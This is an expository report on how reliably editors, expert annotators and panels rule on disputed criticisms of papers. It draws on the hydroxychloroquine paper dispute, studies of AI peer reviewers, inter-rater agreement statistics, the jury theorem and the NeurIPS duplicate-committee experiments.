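# How accurately people rule on disputed criticisms of technical work

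## What an adjudicator decides and the two ways to get it wrong

When a critic says that a paper, proof or program contains an error and the author denies it, someone has to decide who is right. Journal editors, courts and conference committees do this, as do companies that pay outsiders to report bugs in their software. Researchers have mostly measured indirectly how well people judge these disputes, through studies of peer review, staged debates and, recently, tests of AI systems that review papers.

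In March 2020, *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19* (Gautret et al., 2020) reported that a malaria drug cleared the coronavirus from patients' airways. After six days, 14 of 20 treated patients tested negative, compared with 2 of 16 untreated patients. The learned society that co-owns the journal then invited Frits Rosendaal, an epidemiologist in Leiden, to review the paper. Rosendaal (2020), in *Review of: "Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19"*, called the comparison with the control group "meaningless". The two groups came from different centres, the paper gave almost no information about the patients, and the groups plainly differed on the three characteristics it did report (age, sex and symptoms).

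Rosendaal is the critic here, and the complaint about the control group is an objection, meaning a claim that one specific thing in a piece of technical work is wrong or unsupported. The review made ten numbered points, so it contained at least ten objections, each of which could be right or wrong independently of the others. The adjudicator is the person or committee that decides whether an objection is valid, and to uphold an objection is to rule that it is. In this case the adjudicator was the society's executive committee, together with the publisher Elsevier. (The journal's editor-in-chief was one of the paper's authors.) The society's officers wrote in an editorial that some of the concerns about method were "substantiated"; *French hydroxychloroquine study has "major methodological shortcomings"* (Retraction Watch, 2020) quotes the editorial at length. The officers still let the paper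 remain published, arguing that observational data were worth sharing in a pandemic and that the public should see the argument.

Raoult, Million and colleagues (2020) responded to the ruling and the reviews in a reply under the paper's own title. They described the study as a preliminary report on two small groups, pointed to more than 1,600 citations, and pooled 12 studies covering 18,211 patients, which they read as confirming that hydroxychloroquine worked. None of this answers the objection to the original control group, which would be no better even if every later study had found that the drug worked.

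The same reasoning applies to the critics. Larger and more rigorous trials later in 2020 found no benefit from the drug, according to a *Science* news story that Portside's *Sunday Science* reposted. But whether a conclusion is true doesn't determine whether the comparison behind it was sound, so the trials did not settle the objection to the control group either. When the journal's owners retracted Gautret and colleagues' paper in December 2024, they relied mostly on doubts about ethical approval and patient consent. They added that they could not establish "equipoise" between treated and control patients, apparently meaning that the groups were comparable. Five of the authors disputed the retraction. Nearly five years of argument produced no clear ruling on the objection. This is common in real disputes, which is why so much of the research on adjudicators uses errors that the experimenters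 planted.

### True, important, proved

An editor looking at an objection may be asking whether it is true, whether it matters, or whether the critic has shown it to be true. People often confuse these questions, but the answer to any one of them can be yes when the answer to another is no.

Another of Rosendaal's ten points concerned azithromycin, an antibiotic that six of the treated patients also received. A figure in the paper implied that all six had started it on admission. Rosendaal thought it more likely that some had started later, but gave no support for this. The objection may well be true, but an editor could still decline to act on it because Rosendaal had not shown that it was.

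Objections that are true but barely matter are far more common. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an error checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it over 2,500 published machine-learning papers. They checked 316 of the mistakes it flagged, in 60 papers, and confirmed 263 (83%). They judged only 86 of the 263 substantive, meaning that the mistake could change some of the results, alter how a reader interprets them, or cause real confusion. The rest were things like wrong cross-references and harmless typos in formulas. The share they judged substantive is probably higher than it would be in a random sample, because they drew the 60 papers from those in which the checker had already flagged something substantive.

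Whether a criticism is correct sometimes depends on how charitably one reads the paper. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes an AI search for counterexamples in 793 mathematics papers from the preprint server arXiv. Of the 656 papers that predate August 2026, 6% had a major error, one that forces the author to rework a central claim, and 30% had an error with a simple repair. A further 28% were classed as "edge", meaning that the author's intent is clear but the statement as written has a literal gap. For example, a theorem that fails only for the empty set is false, but most mathematicians would call the objection pedantic, and some of them would call it wrong.

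Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, kept the questions separate by asking them in a fixed order. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the critic had supplied enough evidence. The separation isn't perfect, because a criticism also had to be clearly stated to count as correct, but it is much cleaner than in ordinary editorial practice. *Handling of post publication critiques* (2021), a flowchart for editors from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), also treats evidence as a separate step, but it then groups every issue that is "trivial, inaccurate, incorrect, or invalid" together as grounds for rejection.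 A critic whose letter an editor rejects on those grounds can't tell whether the objection was false or merely minor, and neither can anyone who later counts rejected letters to see how often critics are right.

An objection is valid if it is true, however little it matters. It is spurious if it is false, even if the critic made it in good faith. Whether a valid objection calls for a correction, a retraction or no action is a separate decision. In the case of the hydroxychloroquine editorial, for example, the society accepted part of the criticism but changed nothing in the paper.

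### Finding an error and ruling on one

Finding an error in a forty-page proof means reading the whole proof critically, but ruling on the objection that Lemma 4 fails when n = 2 may take five minutes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, compare this gap to the one in computer science between problems a computer can solve quickly and problems whose answers it can check quickly when given the right hint. With an objection as the hint, the adjudicator knows where to look.

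Irving and colleagues, who proposed training AI systems through debates with a human judge, point out a limit to the comparison. A flaw that someone points out may be too hard to judge, because the criticism can have a flaw of its own. In their example debate, Bali looks like a better holiday than Alaska until one side objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The other side then replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who ruled before hearing that reply would have confidently upheld a spurious objection.

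Skill at finding errors is therefore weak evidence of skill at ruling on them, and most recent benchmarks measure finding. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would have scored very well and left someone else to sort the valid objections from the invalid ones.

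The benchmark in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) covers both sides, with 45 paper copies containing planted errors and 15 clean copies in each of two fields, astrophysics and machine learning. For the planted errors, a panel of three AI models decided whether a review had mentioned a known mistake, and all three agreed in 93.5% of 4,084 cases. Matching reviews against an answer key this way is much easier than ruling on complaints about the clean copies, which have no key, so each complaint must be judged on its merits. Where a complaint turns on numbers, the pipeline turns it into a calculation and runs it, which is about as good as adjudication gets. Objections to a control group are harder to turn into calculations.

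### The four outcomes

An objection is valid or spurious, and the adjudicator upholds or rejects it. That gives four possible outcomes, two of them mistakes.

| | The objection is valid | The objection is spurious |
|---|---|---|
| **Adjudicator upholds it** | Correct: a real error comes to light | Mistake: the author takes the blame for an error that isn't there |
| **Adjudicator rejects it** | Mistake: a real error survives | Correct: sound work stands |

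Sensitivity, written s, is the share of valid objections that the adjudicator upholds. The false-upholding rate, f, is the share of spurious objections that the adjudicator upholds. Each describes one column of the table, and neither means much alone, because anyone can reach a sensitivity of 1 by upholding everything. Discrimination, J, is the difference between them:

J = s − f

A perfect adjudicator has J = 1. One who upholds 70% of objections without reading them has s = 0.7 and f = 0.7, so J = 0, as it is for any rule that ignores the content. J is negative for an adjudicator who finds spurious objections more persuasive than valid ones.

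The percentage of correct rulings is a poor measure of how well an adjudicator can tell valid objections from spurious ones. If 95 of 100 objections are spurious, an editor who rejects them all unread is right 95% of the time without distinguishing between them at all.

How far one can trust a ruling depends partly on what share of the objections are valid. For example, if an adjudicator with s = 0.8 and f = 0.2 rules on 100 objections, of which 20 are valid, the adjudicator upholds 16 of the 20 valid ones (0.8 × 20) and 16 of the 80 spurious ones (0.2 × 80). Half of the upheld objections are spurious, even though the adjudicator ruled correctly on 80 of the 100.

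Now let 60 of the 100 be valid. The same adjudicator upholds 48 valid objections and 8 spurious ones, so only one upheld objection in seven is wrong. The adjudicator's skill hasn't changed, and the overall score is still 80 out of 100. In general, if a share p of the objections is valid, then

share of upheld objections that are valid = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Rejections, by contrast, become less reliable as the share of valid objections rises. If 20 of the 100 objections are valid, the adjudicator wrongly rejects 4 of them and rightly rejects 64 spurious ones, so a rejection is nearly always right. If 60 are valid, 12 of the 44 rejections are mistakes. For the checker that Bianchi and colleagues built, about 83 in 100 objections are valid if their confirmations are right. Our adjudicator would then reject roughly 17 valid objections and 14 spurious ones, so more than half of its rejections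 would be wrong. Accepting every objection would be right about 83% of the time, compared with 80% for the adjudicator.

Adjudicators with the same J can also differ in which mistake they favor. One with s = 0.95 and f = 0.35 has a J of 0.6, and so does one with s = 0.65 and f = 0.05. Given the pile with 20 valid objections, the first, more lenient adjudicator upholds 19 valid and 28 spurious objections, while the stricter one upholds 13 valid and 4 spurious. Someone checking pacemaker software might want the lenient adjudicator, and an author whose reputation is at stake would want the strict one.

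These calculations hold only if s and f stay constant when the mix of good and bad criticisms changes. That is optimistic, because an editor who has just read thirty bad letters is unlikely to read the next one with an open mind.

### Who rules, and on how many objections

Adjudicators differ in what they see. Journal editors often have the author's reply, since COPE advises them to invite one and, ideally, to publish it alongside the critique. Area chairs, the senior reviewers who weigh referees' reports at AI conferences, commonly have a reply as well, and courts hear experts from both sides. Bug bounty judges decide whether a reported software flaw is real, and therefore whether the finder gets paid. Expert annotators, whom researchers recruit to label criticisms for a study, may have only the work and the criticism. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, ruled on their 316 flagged mistakes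 without a reply from any author. People who grade the outputs of AI systems are also adjudicators when they decide whether a model's criticism of an answer stands.

Adjudicators all have limited time, and AI systems can now raise objections far faster than people can rule on them. Kim and colleagues note that the conference AAAI-26 ran AI reviewers on all 22,977 submissions to its main track. Bianchi and colleagues checked 2,500 papers with an average of 4.7 flagged mistakes each, which makes well over 11,000 objections, and examined 316 of them by hand.

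Adjudication is manageable on a small scale. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) had AI check a few dozen published mathematics papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez checked each one and found all five to be real. But Castillo-Ramirez is an expert who had only a handful of objections to check, all in familiar areas, and nobody contested them.

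The share of objections that are valid may also be falling. Many mathematicians now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, according to Gehrunger's post in Proofs and Prompts. In its sample of 137 papers from August and September 2026, the search for counterexamples found none for 61%, compared with 36% of the earlier papers, and major errors fell from 6% to 1.5%. The later sample is small and may differ in other ways. But if authors are removing real errors before anyone else looks, a checker that raises false alarms at a steady rate will give adjudicators a smaller proportion of valid objections. A larger share of the objections they uphold will then be wrong, even if they judge as well as before.

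## Experts judging individual criticisms

To measure an adjudicator's sensitivity and false-upholding rate, a researcher needs objections already known to be valid or invalid, and real papers don't come with these. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) sort ten common reviewing criteria by whether anyone can establish the right answer at the time of review. They class only completeness of reporting as relatively reliable. They put technical correctness in a middle group because reviewers can catch some flaws, but deeper ones may stay hidden until much later. Researchers who want to know how well experts judge criticisms have mostly measured agreement instead, by giving the same criticism to two experts separately and counting how often they agree.

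### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two experts each rule correctly on a share a of criticisms, and one expert's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's. Both are right with probability a × a. Both are wrong with probability (1 − a) × (1 − a), and they agree then too, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Altogether,

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Experts who are right 90% of the time agree on 82% of criticisms, and experts who are right 80% of the time agree on 68%. As long as the experts do better than coin-flipping, one can also work backwards from the level of agreement, P, to their accuracy:

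a = (1 + √(2P − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 86%, for example, points to accuracy of about 92%.

The formula assumes that the experts' errors are independent, which is a strong assumption. Two biologists from the same subfield have read the same textbooks, and an unfamiliar statistical argument may fool both of them in the same way. If each is right 80% of the time and they always misjudge the same criticisms, they agree on everything, and the formula gives an accuracy of 100%.

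When two experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 14% of criticisms, their average error rate is at least 7%, whether or not they also share mistakes. Their average accuracy is therefore at most 93%, close to the 92% above. The more mistakes they share, the further their accuracy falls below 93%, and the agreement rate doesn't measure shared mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that neither agreement nor disagreement establishes whether a review is correct.

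### Kappa, AC1 and lopsided labels

The most detailed figures come from Kim and colleagues, who recruited 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. About half the scientists were faculty members and nine were PhD students. Each took only papers they felt qualified to judge, and together they spent 469 hours on the task. The criticisms came from the journals' first-round reviewers and from three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

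The scientists rated most of the criticisms correct: 94% of those from the human reviewer they rated best on each paper, 86% from the one they rated worst, and between 83% and 87% from the three AI reviewers. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms, 908 in all. Each question covers fewer criticisms than the one before because only criticisms that passed a question went on to the next.

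| Question | Criticisms | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| – human-written only | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| – AI-written only | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The 908 pairs of rulings have a kappa of 0.28, which is "fair" on the usual verbal scale, but an AC1 of 0.82, which is "almost perfect" on the same scale.

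Both measures correct raw agreement for the agreement that would arise by chance, and they use the same formula, where P is raw agreement and C is chance agreement:

(P − C) / (1 − C)

They differ in how they estimate C. For Cohen's kappa, C is the agreement one would get if each rater ruled at random, at their usual rates. Kim and colleagues' raters rejected about 11% of criticisms. Two people who each reject 11% at random will both accept about 79% of the time and both reject about 1% of the time, so C is about 80%. The actual agreement of 85.8% is a little over a quarter of the way from 80% to 100%, so kappa is 0.28.

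For AC1 with two possible labels, C is 2r(1 − r), where r is the average share of criticisms that the raters reject. Here, C is about 20%. The reasoning is that raters guess only on hard cases, and that lopsided labels are a sign of few hard cases. If both raters reject equally often, the two versions of C add up to 100%. They are equal when half the labels are rejections and differ more as the labels become more lopsided.

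Kim and colleagues use AC1 as their main measure because kappa is known to come out low when nearly everything gets the same label. That choice is reasonable for measuring how consistently experts label a typical criticism. It is less reassuring for adjudication, where the difficulty is picking out the rare spurious objection, because kappa is sensitive to disagreement about those rare cases.

Kappa can be well above 0.28 even when the labels are lopsided. For *ProReviewer* (2026), an AI reviewing system, two experts checked whether review points were supported by the system's own notes and whether those notes were faithful to the manuscript. On the six papers they both labelled, they agreed 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66. These figures imply that the rarer label covered only about 8% of cases, which is more lopsided than in Kim and colleagues' data. Kappa was higher because the two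 experts mostly picked out the same bad cases. Their task was also easier, because they only had to compare a statement with its source.

Kim and colleagues' conclusion that significance is the most subjective of the three questions depends on the measure of agreement. Raters agreed least on significance by raw agreement or AC1, but by kappa they agreed about as well on significance (0.31) as on correctness (0.28), and better than on evidence (0.12). Raw agreement on significance is low partly because raters chose among three answers instead of two.

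### How often a second expert backs a rejection

Kim and colleagues don't report how many criticisms both raters rejected, but the number can be calculated from their agreement table. The results in the rest of this subsection are this report's own calculations from their published figures.

Both raters called 743 of the 908 criticisms correct, and these make up the significance row. They gave the same ruling on 779 criticisms (85.8%), so they both rejected 36 and split on the other 129. The same calculation, done separately for the human-written and AI-written criticisms, gives counts that reproduce the published kappa and AC1 values.

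| | All | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both called it correct | 743 | 470 | 273 |
| One called it correct, one rejected it | 129 | 87 | 42 |
| Both rejected it | 36 | 11 | 25 |
| Average share that a rater rejected | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| If one rejected it, chance that the other did | 36% | 20% | 54% |

When one scientist rejected a criticism, a second scientist who knew the field agreed only about a third of the time. For human-written criticisms, the second scientist agreed one time in five, compared with one in ten if they had been rejecting at random. Calling every criticism correct would have matched either scientist's rulings about 89% of the time, more often than the two scientists matched each other.

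With one more assumption, the same counts say something about sensitivity (s), the false-upholding rate (f) and discrimination (J). Assume that both raters have the same s and f, and that once an objection is known to be valid (or spurious), one rater's ruling carries no further information about the other's. If a share p of the objections is valid, each rater upholds ps + (1 − p)f of them, and both raters uphold ps² + (1 − p)f². Subtracting the square of the first expression from the second leaves

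p(1 − p) · J²

In Kim and colleagues' data, this is 0.818 − 0.791 = 0.027. One equation can't determine both p and J, but it shows which combinations of them are consistent with that difference.

| If this share of criticisms is valid | s | f | J | Share of rulings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 81% |
| 80% | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 87% |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 91% |
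| 95% | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 92% |

All four rows fit the ratings equally well, so we can't tell from the ratings whether an expert upholds one spurious objection in six or nearly two in three. In all four rows, sensitivity is above 0.9 and an expert is more likely to misjudge a spurious objection than a valid one. In the bottom two rows, though, valid objections are so common that most wrong rulings are still rejections of valid ones. The raters probably shared some mistakes, in which case the true J is lower than the table's value for any given share of valid criticisms.

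By this calculation, if 90% of each kind of criticism were valid, J would be 0.34 for the human-written ones and 0.78 for the AI-written ones. The two kinds looked so different that this gap isn't good evidence that experts judge machines' criticisms more accurately than colleagues'.

The AI reviewers had to state a main point and back it with quotations. On one chemistry paper, an AI reviewer complained that the authors' code passed a matrix to a standard solver with no safeguard against numerical breakdown, and quoted the lines. A human reviewer of the same paper asked whether the authors would advise using certain more elaborate methods. A rater can check the complaint about the code, but the question makes almost no claim that could be right or wrong. The contrast also rests on small numbers, with 11 joint rejections in one group and 25 in the other.

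### What counts as incorrect

Some of the 129 split rulings were probably not disagreements about the facts. Kim and colleagues told raters to choose "not correct" if they had any slight doubt, including doubt about whether the criticism was clearly stated. Two scientists could agree about the paper and still split because one was stricter about vague wording. The raters had no training or calibration session to settle on a common standard. Kim and colleagues also left the authors' replies and the editors' letters out of the rating sheets, so the raters ruled without them.

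Unreliable rulings also affect the comparison between AI and human reviewers. Averaged by paper, the raters called 92.3% of the best human reviewer's criticisms correct, against 86.2% of GPT-5.2's. If the raters' s and f are the same for human and AI criticisms, the gap in upheld criticisms equals J times the gap in valid ones, so with a J of 0.55 the six-point gap would imply a real gap of about 11 points. But the kappas of 0.12 and 0.47 give some reason to doubt that s and f are the same. The raters also chose the best human reviewer after judging that reviewer's criticisms, which would tend to raise the human figure.

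*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like much better agreement. Three PhD students scored 226 criticisms of seven papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that posts its reviews online. The headline agreement figure, 0.597, is a Spearman correlation averaged over the three pairs of students, not a percentage or a kappa. It measures agreement on a yes-or-no label for whether a criticism is both sound and serious enough to threaten one of the paper's main claims. For soundness alone, the nearest thing to validity, the correlation was 0.640.

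With yes-or-no labels, this correlation is never lower than kappa, and the two are equal when both raters say yes equally often. So kappa was at most about 0.6, roughly twice the figure for correctness in Kim and colleagues' study. Raw agreement was probably no better than in that study. If the students gave the label to 27% of criticisms, as an AI grader did across the full dataset of 23,215, a kappa of 0.597 corresponds to raw agreement of about 84%, slightly below Kim and colleagues' 85.8%. But the students would have agreed more often on yes labels. When one student said yes, another would have said yes about 70% of the time.

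The AI grader classed 45% of the criticisms in *PaperCritic* as not sound. An earlier project on the same conference, led by the same researcher, found a much lower rate. In *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students labeled reviews of 40 ICLR papers, and 15.2% of the weaknesses that reviewers had listed were incorrect or contained incorrect premises. One reason for the gap is how the two projects treat doubtful cases, which can change the classification of many criticisms. *PaperCritic* counts a criticism scored "uncertain" as not sound, while *ReviewScore* counts a middle score of 3 out of 5 as acceptable. The datasets also differ in other ways. For example, more than a third of the *PaperCritic* criticisms are AI-written.

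### Criticisms that are partly right

A criticism often contains several claims, though asking whether it is correct treats it as one. Ryu and colleagues noticed in early discussions that people's scores diverged when a criticism mixed true and false premises or rested on an unstated false premise, because each person was deciding, without saying so, which part mattered most.

*ReviewScore* used a language model to rewrite each argued criticism as a list of premises and a conclusion, including premises the reviewer had left unstated. A logic-checking program tested whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and the model tried again if it didn't. Students then scored each premise from 1 to 5 for truth. In 244 hours, they labelled 657 review points, including 422 arguments with a total of 1,748 premises.

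Agreement remained modest. Ryu and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that handles graded scores and more than two raters. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across five groups of three students, the median alpha was 0.30, and the range was −0.04 to 0.43. Agreement was lowest for arguments, the criticisms that had been split into premises. Their median alpha was 0.15, and two groups were just below zero.

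Splitting up an argument may help people see where they disagree without reducing their disagreement. An average argument had about four premises, and under one of the two scoring rules, the whole argument fails if any premise is false. If two people agree on 95% of premises, and their disagreements fall at random, they agree on all four premises only 81% of the time. The method clearly helped with AI graders. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored premises instead of whole arguments, the kappa between its scores and the students' rose from 0.15 to 0.38.

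Knowledge of the topic also seems to matter. The two groups whose members had published the most had the highest agreement, with alphas of 0.43 and 0.39. Ryu and colleagues traced most of the disagreement in the two groups with the lowest alphas to annotators whose research was furthest from the papers. With only five groups, this is suggestive at best, but an editor who picks an adjudicator from a neighboring field should probably expect less reliable rulings.

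Other criticisms are hard to rule on because they are matters of taste. One reviewer in the *ReviewScore* data wrote that a paper's experimental findings were "somewhat trivial". Three students rated the truth of this criticism 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, and two AI models each rated it 2. It's hard to see what evidence could show that any of them was wrong.

The annotators for *CLAIMCHECK* (2025), who were also its authors, had the same problem. In a pilot, they agreed well on whether a criticism was about novelty (alpha 0.78) and moderately on whether it was about related work (0.52), but alpha was only 0.18 for whether they agreed with the criticism. Experts can evidently understand a criticism the same way and still disagree about whether it is valid.

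### Rulings made with the author's reply in hand

In a real dispute, the adjudicator has usually heard the author's side. Few of these studies include it, and those that do have no answer key to check the rulings against.

*LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) required its annotators to read the online discussion between authors and reviewers, which was optional for the *ReviewScore* students. The annotators read each paper, all of its reviews, the authors' rebuttals and the senior reviewer's summary, and then marked the parts of each review that were "deficient", for example because they contained a factual error or misread the paper. Two annotators worked on each paper without seeing each other's labels. They marked 713 of the 11,376 segments in 380 reviews, or about 6%. The researchers chose not to rely on the authors' rebuttals alone to identify wrong criticisms, partly because rebuttals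 don't address every deficient passage.

*Defend* (2026), which describes a system that drafts rebuttals, matched 185 pieces of review from four of those papers to the passages where the authors had answered them. An annotator and a second person who verified the labels agreed on 86% of the decisions about which pieces were deficient. That is almost exactly the raw agreement in Kim and colleagues' study, where nobody saw a reply. The similarity is weak evidence that replies make no difference, because the sample was only four papers and the annotator worked from an AI model's predictions, which could have pulled the labels in one direction. If deficient pieces were as rare as in the parent dataset, 86% would also be easy to reach.

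In the closest thing to a direct test of the author's reply, Ryu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 score the *ReviewScore* criticisms with and without the authors' responses. With the responses, the kappa between the model's scores and the students' labels rose from 0.33 to 0.38. The gain was larger for bare claims (0.13 to 0.23), but agreement fell slightly for reviewers' questions. The students could read the responses too, so agreement may have risen because the model now had the same material. It could rise this way even if an author's reply was mistaken, as long as it persuaded both the model and the students.

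The same problem affects benchmarks that take the outcome of a discussion as the truth. *CoCoReviewBench* uses exchanges between reviewers, authors and senior reviewers to filter unreliable reviews out of a set covering 3,900 conference papers. This sensibly removes criticisms that a reviewer withdrew after being corrected, but it can't show how often the wrong side gives way in such discussions.

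### Editors' ratings and planted flaws

One older study, by Callaham and colleagues (*JAMA*, 1998), did have an answer key, because the researchers sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript with deliberate flaws. They counted how many flaws each reviewer reported. They also collected the scores, from 1 to 5, that one journal's editors gave every review over three and a half years, which covered 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers.

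Among the 124 reviewers of the fictitious manuscript, a reviewer's average score from editors had a correlation of 0.53 with the number of flaws that reviewer reported. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. The editors' scores therefore reflected a real difference between reviewers, but the average scores explained less than 30% of the variation in flaws reported. A single score was a much weaker signal than the average, because only about a fifth of the variation in scores came from differences between reviewers.

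In this study, Callaham and colleagues compared the flaw counts with each reviewer's average score across reviews, so an editor never had to decide whether a particular complaint about the fictitious manuscript was right. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) describes the study differently, as one in which editors rated the reviews of the flawed manuscript itself, which would have been closer to adjudication.

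Goldberg and colleagues' own experiment was much larger, with 24,638 evaluations of reviews from the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, but it had no planted flaws. Evaluators of the same review disagreed about its quality 28% to 32% of the time, about as often as reviewers disagree about papers. They also gave higher scores to reviews that the researchers had padded with empty text. A score for a whole review also depends on the tone and coverage of its criticisms, as well as their validity. In Callaham and colleagues' study, a reviewer who found six real flaws and invented four more could well have earned a high score from the editors, and the flaw count would have left out the four invented ones.

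## Committees and panels

If one expert's ruling is unreliable, the usual remedy is to ask several. Journals consult more than one referee, conferences put a group of reviewers under an area chair, and an executive committee ruled on the hydroxychloroquine paper. Panels work when their members' mistakes cancel out, which requires that each member be right more often than wrong and that they don't all make the same mistakes.

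### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote is right when every voter has the same chance of being right and their mistakes are independent. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such judges the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. Judges who are usually wrong do worse together than alone. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

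The whole benefit of a three-judge panel comes from its unanimous rulings. If each judge is right with probability a, then by a formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that wins by d votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − a)/a)^d)

When a panel's ruling is decided by one vote, it is no more reliable than the ruling of a single judge. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a 2–1 ruling is right 70% of the time and a 3–0 ruling 93% of the time. Such panels split 2–1 in 63% of cases, so an editor who announces the ruling without the vote omits information the author would want about how reliable it is.

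Judges can also be accurate overall but wrong more often than not about one type of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the usual version of the theorem requires judges to be right more often than not about both guilty and innocent defendants. For objections, this means that sensitivity (s) must be above 0.5 and the false-upholding rate (f) below it. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study may not have met the second condition. If 80% of the criticisms they rated were valid, their ratings imply that each expert upheld 97% of valid objections and 56% of spurious ones. Three such experts voting independently would uphold nearly all the valid objections and 59% of the spurious ones. Adding the two experts would not improve discrimination (J), which would stay at 0.41.

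Requiring all three of these experts to agree before upholding an objection would help much more. They would then uphold 91% of the valid objections and 18% of the spurious ones, for a J of 0.74. This rule works well for them because they are lenient. Judges with s = 0.7 and f = 0.3 would uphold only a third of valid objections under the same rule.

### Mistakes that panel members share

Judges who see the same evidence can make the same mistakes even if they never talk to each other. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, where it becomes evidence that every juror sees. Adding jurors reduces errors in interpreting the evidence, but it can't correct evidence that points the wrong way, so the accuracy of a jury of any size can't exceed the probability that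 the evidence isn't misleading.

The members of a panel that rules on an objection all read the same file, which contains the objection and the reply. Suppose that this file is misleading in one dispute out of five, perhaps because the author's reply describes a check that nobody ran, and that each member interprets it correctly five times in six. Each member is then right 70% of the time, like Condorcet's judges, but adding members improves the panel's accuracy much less than it does for those judges.

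| Number of judges | Each right 70%, independent mistakes | Each right 40%, independent mistakes | Each right 70%, file misleading in one case in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 75.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 77.9% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 21.3% | 79.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80% |

A panel can exceed this limit by collecting its own evidence, for example by having each member rerun the analysis separately. Mathematics is also a partial exception, because a proof contains everything an ideal reader would need to rule on it, though the panel's members may still all misread it in the same way.

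The ceiling on a majority's accuracy is hard to estimate in practice. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses correlations measured between AI models from different families. If each agent is right 80% of the time, a majority vote would still be wrong in about 4% to 18% of cases, or 21% to 90% of a single agent's error rate, however many agents voted. Human experts may share more or fewer of their mistakes than these models do. Measuring how often pairs of experts err together would only partly settle the question, because groups with identical pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work.

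### The same papers before two committees

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions, chosen at random, to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They split the reviewers at random into two committees, and both committees reviewed the same 166 papers. Both accepted 22 of these, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43.

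*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees didn't know that any paper had a second copy. The submitters knew, and the organizers asked them to answer each set of reviews independently.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
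| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 2021 figure slightly overstates agreement because the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, compared with 38.7% expected by chance. With or without the withdrawn papers, Cohen's kappa is roughly a third, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a little above the 0.28 for pairs of individual experts who judged whether a criticism was correct.

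Choosing papers is very different from ruling on objections, though. A committee that can accept only a quarter of papers has to rank them, and two committees could agree about every objection and still rank the papers differently. After correcting for how harsh each reviewer was, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the paper didn't share. Those scores reflect novelty as well as rigor. Many of the disagreements in 2021 were also close calls. Disagreement fell to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted adjacent recommendations as agreement for papers that an area chair had marked as able to move up or down.

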